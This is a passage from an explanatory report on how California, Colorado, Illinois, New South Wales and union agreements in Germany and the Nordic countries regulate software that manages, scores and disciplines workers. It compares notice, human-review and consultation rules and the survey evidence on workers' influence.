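The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Bill Text* (2025), would have required employers to notify affected workers in writing at least 30 days before introducing such a system. The notice would have had to describe the decisions involved, the data the system used and any quota it set or measured, including the penalty for missing the quota. Employers could not have relied solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate anyone. If they relied primarily on it, a human reviewer would have had to examine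 the output and gather any other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The worker could then have asked for a copy of the last 12 months of data behind the decision.

Earlier drafts of SB 7 included a right of appeal, but the version that passed did not. A reviewer could therefore have confirmed a dismissal without hearing from the worker. The Amazon worker whom the system wrongly recorded as taking an hour's break kept her record clean because her manager believed her account. SB 7 would not have required anyone to ask for that account.

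Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces his veto message. He accepted that such systems can harm workers but criticised "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, because employers can use ratings to reward good staff. According to *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, he also thought the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules "partially covered" some uses.

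The criticism of the notices is partly fair, since a shop would have had to send one for a program that fills shifts as well as for one that proposes dismissals. But the notice was the only part of SB 7 through which workers would have learned about a system before it affected them.

### The version he signed

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in 2026. The legislature weakened it further over the summer. The table compares SB 7 with the new bill as it stood in June and as Newsom signed it, using the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

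| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | 30 days | None | None |
| Human check on discipline and dismissal | Review the output and gather other relevant information | Investigate independently | Corroborate the decision, if need be with the system's own data |
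| What the worker can get | A copy of 12 months of data | The same copy, plus the system's output and the supporting evidence | A description of the data |

The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer that relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss an employee must tell them so in writing when it announces the decision, confirm that a person corroborated it, and name somebody to contact. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision.

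The change to the human check matters most. If a faulty scanner misses 300 of a picker's scans, software might propose a warning for her low rate. An independent investigator might ask her what happened or look at the orders she filled. Under the signed law, a reviewer may corroborate the warning using the data that produced it. The scan log will match the rate because the program calculated the rate from the log. A careful reviewer could still find the fault, but the law doesn't require the steps that would reveal it.

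A smaller change concerns predictions. SB 7 would have barred employers from using software to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. The signed law bars them from using it to "predict and take adverse action". The Assembly committee describes a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups or locations at high risk of organising. An employer may not break the signed law if it uses such a score to decide where to hold anti-union meetings but punishes nobody. The EU's platform directive forbids platforms from making such predictions at all.

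Employees did gain one useful procedural rule. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. Without that rule, employers could easily avoid the law, which doesn't define "primarily". A manager can always say that a score was one factor among several, and the employer holds the records that would show whether that is true.

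The law probably leaves out most Uber drivers, because California treats ride-hailing drivers as independent contractors if their platform meets certain conditions. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's registered opponents. The law probably also leaves out software that follows simple rules. A database that ends an employee's access on a set date, as happened to Ibrahim Diallo, doesn't use machine learning or statistics, and the law expressly excludes databases and calculators.

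Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026 along with other AI bills. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions had pressed him to sign nine bills and said his decisions would affect their support for any presidential run. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. Johnson also quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. SB 947 doesn't stop employers from scoring empathy. It would help Pillion only if Kaiser relied on the score to discipline her, because a person would then have to check it first.

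### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency has separate rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to a business if its annual revenue is above roughly $28 million, it handles the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households, or it earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small restaurant is therefore exempt, however much it relies on software to manage its workers.

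Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules cover only software that makes significant decisions, including employment decisions, without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves warnings without reading them would not meet this test.

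If software decides alone, a business covered by the rules must tell the worker, before using it, what the system does and which kinds of information affect the output. If she asks afterwards, the business must tell her how the system processed her data and what output it produced. The business must also let her either opt out beforehand, so that it decides her case another way, or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

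The regulations make an exception to the opt-out for software that only allocates work or sets pay, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. When the exception applies, a picker or shift worker can still learn how the software assigns her work but can't insist that a person assign it instead.

SB 947 requires a person to corroborate a dismissal that rests mainly on software. If that person does the job well, the privacy rules no longer apply, because a human was involved in the decision, and the worker loses the access and appeal rights those rules would have given her. The Amsterdam ruling on Uber had a similar effect. But the privacy rules would cover some cases that SB 947 misses. They apply to any computation that replaces a human decision, so at a large enough company they could cover a dismissal like Diallo's, which involved no AI.

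### Colorado and Illinois

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with SB 26-189. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's privacy duties. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes the change as part of a wider shift among states from mandatory bias audits to disclosure.

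The new law covers more employers than California's privacy rules because it has no minimum employer size. It also covers more software, since it includes any tool whose output helps a person decide and affects the result. An employer could not avoid it merely by having a manager make the final decision. However, the law concerns major decisions such as hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, so it probably doesn't cover most daily scheduling and task allocation.

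In Colorado, employers must give workers a general notice that they use such a system, and a prominent public statement is enough. After a decision goes against a worker, the employer has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The worker can also correct wrong personal data and ask for a meaningful human review. National Law Review notes that Colorado's general privacy law gives most employees none of these rights.

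Zweifel-Keegan notes that workers can't correct opinions, predictions or scores. Suppose a program gives an employee a reliability score of 41 out of 100, partly because it counts 12 absences when she had two, and her employer refuses her a promotion. She can have the absence count corrected, but whether anybody then recalculates her score or reconsiders the promotion depends on the human review.

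A worker can't sue under Colorado's artificial intelligence law if her employer ignores her. Argento, Gordon and Wang explain in *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* that only the state attorney general can enforce it. The outcome therefore depends on how many cases that office can take.

Illinois's HB 3773, which AI Law Tracker lists as in effect since 1 January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act to cover discrimination through AI. An employer breaks the law if its use of AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline or dismissal has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Employers also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. The law does not prohibit a system that treats all workers equally harshly. Employers must tell workers that they use AI in these decisions.

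### Congress and the White House

Federal bills would give workers across the country similar rights, but none has become law. The No Robot Bosses Act, which Senators Bob Casey and Brian Schatz introduced in 2023, would have stopped employers from relying exclusively on automated systems for employment decisions. It would also have required them to test the systems for bias before use and provide human oversight. A companion bill, the Stop Spying Bosses Act, would have required employers to disclose how they monitor staff and banned some monitoring. Any bill the present Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

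The more active federal effort has been to stop states from regulating AI. In the summer of 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to block state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's original law by name.

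An executive order can't cancel a state law, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. California and Colorado both adopted their new laws after the order. The order may still have some effect, because a state that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write a narrower law. Employers in Colorado had also objected to the 2024 version, so the order alone doesn't explain why the state replaced it.

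### New South Wales and the safety approach

New South Wales passed its Digital Work Systems amendment to the state's Work Health and Safety Act in early 2026 and left the start date to a government proclamation. The amendment defines a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation, an online platform or software. This definition covers an attendance-points program with fixed rules, so an employer can't avoid it by arguing that its software isn't AI.

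A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way such a system allocates work doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. In particular, it has to consider whether the system leads to:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable measures for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination.

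Under Australian safety law, what is "reasonably practicable" depends on how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, what the business knows or ought to know about it, and which remedies are available. Cost is the last factor considered, and it excuses a business only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Contractors count as workers, so a contract courier has the same protection as a warehouse employee.

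The amendment relies on the existing safety enforcement system. Inspectors from SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, can enter a workplace without waiting for a complaint, demand documents and order an employer to fix a problem by a set date. Elected health and safety representatives who have completed the training can also issue provisional notices. Union officials who hold a safety permit could already enter a workplace to look into a suspected breach. The amendment lets them require reasonable help to inspect the digital work system, under guidelines from SafeWork NSW.

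### A target that rises every month

Suppose a warehouse program sets a picking target of 200 items an hour in January and raises it by 2% each month. Each increase is small, but the target reaches 234 in September and 254 the following January. By then a picker has about 14 seconds for each item instead of 18, and must pick about 540 more items over a ten-hour shift. A picker who manages a steady 230 meets the target through August and falls short in September, when the program proposes a written warning.

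Under California's SB 947, if the employer relied primarily on the program, a person must corroborate the warning, and the worker can ask for a description of her data. But the data are correct, since she picked 230 and the target was 234. The reviewer can honestly confirm the warning because the review doesn't consider whether anyone should have to meet that target.

Other Californian laws deal more directly with the target. The warehouse quota law requires the employer to disclose it and forbids any target that leaves no time for breaks. SB 947 also forbids employers to use software to violate safety law, but the state's rule on repetitive strain applies only after doctors have diagnosed injuries in at least two people doing the same job within a year. The privacy rules give her no further protection, because a manager has reviewed the warning. Colorado's law would help her mainly if she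 lost her job or her pay fell, and she would again be asking for a review of one outcome.

In New South Wales an inspector could investigate in March, before anyone had missed a target or been hurt. She could ask who chose 2%, whether the increases ever stop, and what the employer did to check the risk before each one. If reports of wrist pain had risen along with the target, she could order the employer to freeze the target until it had assessed the risk. If the employer had ignored an internal study of safe repetition like Amazon's Elderwand, the study would count against it as evidence of what it knew.

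| | California | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers protection | Discipline or dismissal based mainly on software | A risk to health from the way software allocates work |
| What the picker can do | Get a notice and a description of her data | Raise the target with her safety representative or the regulator |
| What an official can do | Check whether a person corroborated the decision, and fine the employer | Examine the target and order the employer to change it |
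| Whose case it addresses | One worker's | Everyone's on that task |

The safety approach suits this case better, but the amendment gives no figure for an unreasonable workload, so an inspector has to prove that 234 items an hour is a risk in that building. Washington State's regulator failed to prove something similar about Amazon in 2024. Naming performance measures as a hazard should make this easier to prove, but an inspector will still need evidence on injuries, and strain can take months to appear.

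It also does little for a worker with a purely individual complaint. If the target were an easy 150 and the picker lost her job because of a broken scanner, an inspector might find no health risk to act on. California's law at least gives her written notice and a name to contact. Since the two laws address different failures, a state could adopt both without much overlap.

No outcome data exist for either law. Queensland would be a good comparison for the Australian law, because it has a similar safety act without this amendment. Researchers could compare injury claims from large warehouses in the two states before and after the duty begins. Harknett and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to study sleep and schedules in Seattle.

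### Cost and trade secrets

Business groups object most to the cost. In California, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce told legislators that SB 947 would regulate low-risk uses, burden small firms and discourage tools that might reduce bias. Supporters responded by citing a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about staff and a fifth of those let it decide without human input. That would be 12% of managers, though an online poll by a careers website is weak evidence of the exact share.

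The cost of a law depends on what triggers its duties. A firm with 1,000 staff that disciplines 50 people a year based on software output would need 50 reviews under SB 947. If each review took an hour at $60 an hour, the total would be $3,000 a year. SB 7 would also have required the firm to describe every system it used, including those that never harmed anyone. Emailing the descriptions would have cost almost nothing, but someone would have had to find out what each vendor's product did and keep the descriptions up to date. Newsom objected to that work, and SB 947 no longer requires it.

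The fines are small, at $500 a violation. Skipping all 50 reviews would cost $25,000, well above the cost of doing them, but only if the state found every case. Public enforcers can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Opponents warned that any misstep would lead to expensive litigation. The law names only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers, but a general California statute lets employees sue on the state's behalf over labour violations, so the worry has some basis.

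In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado published its revised draft rules on 6 October, less than three months before the law takes effect. The state has not estimated what compliance will cost. Its lawyers replied that they would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. The request is fair because employers haven't yet seen the final rules, but a delay would leave workers without the right to a review for another year. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

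Trade secrets matter less in the American laws, because those laws give workers little information that a competitor would want. SB 947 entitles an employee to a description of her own data. The legislature removed provisions in the June version that would also have required disclosure of the product's name, its output and any impact assessments. California's privacy rules let a business leave trade secrets out of its notices.

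Australian employers had more to object to, since the New South Wales amendment gives union officials access to the software. An official might see how a retailer forecasts demand or what it pays for a product, which might help a union in a pay dispute. As safeguards, officials must suspect a breach before they inspect, and they need a permit, which they can lose for misusing it. Much of the risk also depends on what the official inspects. To judge the rising target, the official needs the monthly figures, the rule that raises them and the injury log. An employer could show these without revealing its source code, and none of them would let a rival rebuild the program.

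## Agreements with unions and works councils

Workers can also limit management software by bargaining with their employer. A union negotiates for its members, and the resulting collective agreement binds the employer. Germany also has works councils, which employees at a workplace elect whether or not they belong to a union. An agreement can set rules for one particular program, while a statute has to suit every employer in a country. The EU's platform directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives, but an agreement can give those representatives a say in the decision.

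### What employers must do before and after

| Agreement or right | Before using the software | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| German works councils | Get the council's consent | Keep to the agreed uses and negotiate any changes |
| Company agreements at Norwegian banks | Discuss any new measurement system with the union | Use the data only for the agreed purpose |
| Just Eat in Spain, 2021 | Tell representatives how its algorithms affect working conditions | Keep people overseeing the algorithms and answer to a joint committee |
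| UPS and the Teamsters, 2023 | Leave out cameras that film drivers in the cab | Find evidence beyond tracking data before dismissing a driver, except for dishonesty |

The German right is the strongest of the four. According to the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, works councils have a right to co-decide on technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Haufe, a legal publisher, says the right applies to any device that makes monitoring possible, whatever the employer intends. It could therefore cover a scheduling program that records who refuses shifts. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, so the council can delay the software and change its terms but can't always block it.

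An employer that bypasses the works council may still keep some of what it gained. In *1 ABR 31/19* (2021), Germany's highest labour court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, ruled that a council can have the breach ended but not its consequences reversed. For example, if a warehouse installs a tracking program without the council's consent and uses the data to reorganise its teams, the council can have the program switched off but can't use the same claim to restore the old teams.

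In an agreement with Spain's two largest unions, the food-delivery company Just Eat gave couriers employee status and a say over the app. Spanish law already entitled works councils to learn the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. The agreement added a committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives, and barred the company's algorithms from using data such as sex or nationality.

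The UPS contract requires the company to confirm most serious offences by direct observation or other corroborating evidence before dismissing a driver flagged by its tracking system. California's SB 947 lets a reviewer corroborate a decision with the system's own data, so the contract protects a driver with a faulty GPS unit better than the law does.

At a Norwegian bank with its headquarters abroad, a union used an agreement to stop software that managers had introduced without discussing it with the union first. The system measured time at the computer, and staff had to log out to go to the toilet. *Algorithmic governance in Norway* (2024) describes the case, drawing on interviews with union representatives in finance and the news media. It was published by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank close to Europe's social democrats. The news media's general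 agreement also requires companies to inform representatives before deciding on new technology, but in practice representatives usually become involved only after management has chosen it.

Recent German initiatives vary in how much they bind employers. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, IG Metall, the country's largest industrial union, let its roughly 2,500 employees try out AI in a protected setting, then used the experience to write binding agreements that encourage some uses and rule out others. Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026) sets out ten non-binding principles that the research institute drew up with the services union ver.di. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that the main employers' and union federations agreed in December 2026 on a joint position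 on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination.

### Bus drivers in Finland and drivers in Sweden

In *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, which shares its title with the OECD's survey report, Cox and Oosterwijk (2024) draw on 47 interviews and two focus groups from seven sectors in Finland, Sweden and Norway. They conclude that workers' involvement was the most important factor in how new technology affected a workplace.

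| | Finnish bus company | Swedish passenger transport |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drive more efficiently and win city contracts | Fit rides into times set by the customer |
| Consultation | Union representatives took part as the company assessed the system | Drivers and middle managers had little involvement |
| Access to data | Drivers could see and compare their results | The customer had much of the control, and nobody had formally told drivers their data rights |
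| Result | Drivers made a friendly contest of the figures | Drivers had to phone for permission to take a toilet break |

In FEPS's *Algorithmic Management and Workplace Digitalisation in Finland* (2024), a union expert credits the bus company's success to an existing habit of cooperation, which makes it hard to tell what difference consultation over this particular system made. The account also comes from the expert, not the drivers. But a worker at another Finnish transport company said a similar system for tracking fuel efficiency "felt like the employer was pressing the boot on us", so the technology alone doesn't explain the drivers' enthusiasm.

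Access to data can also help workers defend themselves. Some Finnish drivers used accurate records to refute accusations of lateness or speeding. Elsewhere in the sector, one worker waited more than three months for a copy of their data, although the GDPR normally allows an employer one month.

Bargaining with their own employer could hardly solve the Swedish drivers' problem, because the customer, such as a municipality that buys rides for its residents, controlled the scheduling system. Drivers could report problems only to their managers, who had little opportunity or incentive to raise them with the customer. Håkansta, Lind and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Management*, found that drivers had mostly become resigned to the system. An agreement would help them more if the customer had to accept its terms when buying the service.

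### The same survey software at two Norwegian employers

Two Norwegian workplaces that bought the same product, Winningtemp, allow a closer comparison. The software sends staff a short questionnaire every two weeks about their mood, motivation and satisfaction with their managers. Staff answer with one of four smileys, none of them neutral, and managers see the team's results on a dashboard.

At the first workplace, management told the union representative about the system two weeks before the launch. The representative asked to change questions that didn't fit the workplace, but the personnel department refused because a Winningtemp consultant had said this would invalidate the results. When the representative criticised the system at a presentation, a director accused them of trying to ruin it for everyone. Staff now mostly choose happy smileys "to avoid trouble".

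At the second, a bank, the union representative sat in the senior group that introduced the software. The group removed some questions, reworded others and added its own. It encouraged staff to write comments and arranged for teams to discuss the results. The representative argued that the aim couldn't be for every result to be green.

Involving representatives early probably gave the bank better information as well as a better reception, since managers learn nothing from a dashboard full of insincere smileys. However, FEPS relied on the representatives' accounts, and the one who helped design the bank's version had a reason to think well of it. FEPS also didn't compare stress, sick leave or turnover at the two employers.

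### Measuring the effect of having a say

*Computer in Command* (Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard, 2024), published by the same think tank, used a survey to test whether workers' influence changes how management software affects them. Five unions sent the survey to members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, mainly in warehouses and customer service, and 6,769 took part. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1 on exposure to eight kinds of software and on influence. They based the influence score on one question about company decisions in general and another about consultation on new computer systems.

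The table shows the estimated difference between workers with no such software and those with the most, on scales that also run from 0 to 1. The researchers adjusted for factors such as age, pay, sector and country.

| Outcome | Workers with no influence | Workers with the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| Trust between staff and managers | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Job satisfaction and motivation | −0.12 | +0.04 |
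| Workload | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Stress | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Job insecurity | +0.15 | +0.19 |

Among workers with the most influence, the software had no significant link with autonomy, trust or satisfaction. Few workers have that much influence, however. For autonomy, the researchers' estimate is

difference = −0.249 + 0.311 × influence,

which reaches zero at an influence score of 0.80. The median worker scored 0.25, which gives a difference of −0.17. At that level, influence removes only about a third of the loss of autonomy, so most employers would have to consult far more than they do now to remove it all.

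Jensen and colleagues conclude that the software appears to increase workload, stress and job insecurity regardless of how much influence workers have. For stress, it is less clear that influence makes no difference. The estimated increase in stress is about half as large among workers with the most influence, but so few people reported high influence that the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to nearly the whole increase.

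Clear explanations from management also helped, but less fully. Among workers who said management always explained its decisions clearly, the software was still linked to lower autonomy (−0.07) and trust (−0.09). An employer that only announces its software therefore probably won't get the same results as one that lets staff change it.

The survey can't show that consultation caused any of these differences. Employers that consult staff may also treat them better in other ways, and a contented worker may rate both influence and autonomy highly. The survey covered only union members, and only 15.3% of those invited took part. It measured how much influence workers felt they had rather than whether an agreement existed. The OECD's experiment in three German firms is better suited to showing cause but is much smaller.

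Comparisons between countries suggest that representatives achieve more when the law supports them. Lloyd and Payne (2023), in *Trade unions, digitalisation and country effects*, found that a Norwegian banking union did more than its British counterpart to improve outcomes for workers on digital monitoring. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) compared contact centres at similar telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. The German works council could rely on its right to co-decide, while the Norwegian union turned to the data protection authority after failing to reach a compromise with management over software that could record workers' screens. Works councils are also one proposed explanation for the differences between countries in AIM-WORK.

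### Workplaces without representatives

Most of this evidence comes from unusually highly unionised countries. In 2019, between 50% and 67% of workers in the four Nordic countries belonged to a union, compared with an average of 16% across the OECD. Even there, many workplaces are tiny. More than 90% of Finland's nearly 40,000 retail businesses have fewer than ten employees. German workplaces can elect a council once they have five employees, but most small firms don't have one, and without one nobody can exercise the council's right to co-decide.

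Sector-wide agreements can fill part of this gap. In Sweden they cover more than 90% of employees, including many who aren't in a union. But a sector agreement can hardly specify which questions a particular program may ask, as the Norwegian bank's representative did. Klengel (2026), who directs a labour law institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that works councils are doing their best to limit the risks of AI but will need standards that apply beyond single companies.

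Not every worker who has a representative feels free to use one. Håkansta and colleagues found that Swedish retail workers on insecure contracts were reluctant to object to software because they feared losing extra shifts. Those workers are also the most exposed to a scheduling program's decisions.

### Knowing enough to negotiate

Representatives can't bargain over software they don't know about. At one Norwegian bank, the union discovered by chance that the employer was recording everything staff wrote or said in Microsoft Teams. The law requires banks to record some customer conversations, and the system couldn't separate these from the rest. As an interim solution, the two sides agreed that the bank would record everything but nobody would use the recordings. The agreement limits the harm only if managers keep to it, and the union would have trouble finding out if they didn't.

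Suppliers make this harder. Norwegian representatives said they heard only the suppliers' sales arguments, and that products from the largest technology companies were almost impossible to influence and kept changing after the purchase. Sometimes the employer doesn't have the information either. A Finnish supermarket representative asked how long the shift-planning software allowed for stocking different products, since toothbrushes and minced beef take different amounts of time. The employer didn't have separate figures, so the discussion ended.

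Training and outside help can narrow the gap in technical knowledge. The KI-Campus course *KI & Mitbestimmung* teaches German works councils how AI works and helps them draft an agreement. Since 2021, German law has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI, so the employer normally pays. Norway's main agreement between unions and employers provides for a union representative who specialises in data. A Norwegian legal expert told FEPS that representatives don't need to understand a system to discuss its principles. They can, for example, discuss a rule that nobody may lose their job on a score alone, but they need technical knowledge to judge whether the score is accurate.

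### Employers' worries about delay

German employers say bargaining takes too long. They want to limit and speed up works councils' involvement in certain cases so that companies can act more freely in a crisis or a restructuring, according to *Arbeitgeber* (2026), a news agency report. IG Metall opposes the idea. Bitkom (2023) proposes a narrower change that would let councils co-decide only when an employer actually uses data to monitor staff.

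Bitkom has a point, because almost any modern program records who did what, so a council can claim a say over a shared calendar. But its rule would make the council's rights depend on how the employer uses the data, which can change after the software is installed. Finland shows how a narrower trigger can fail. Its law requires consultation on significant changes, but retail representatives said employers often presented new technology as too minor to qualify. Cox and Oosterwijk therefore suggest a precautionary rule requiring employers to involve representatives unless the employer can prove the technology poses no risk.

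A deadline for the council's answer would address delay more directly than a narrower right, which wouldn't speed up the remaining negotiations. The deadline would have to allow time for an expert to examine the software, and an employer could shorten the process by asking the vendor for documentation before signing the contract. Consulting early can also save an employer from paying for a system that doesn't work as intended. The first Norwegian workplace, for example, bought a system whose questions staff mostly answered with happy smileys to avoid trouble.
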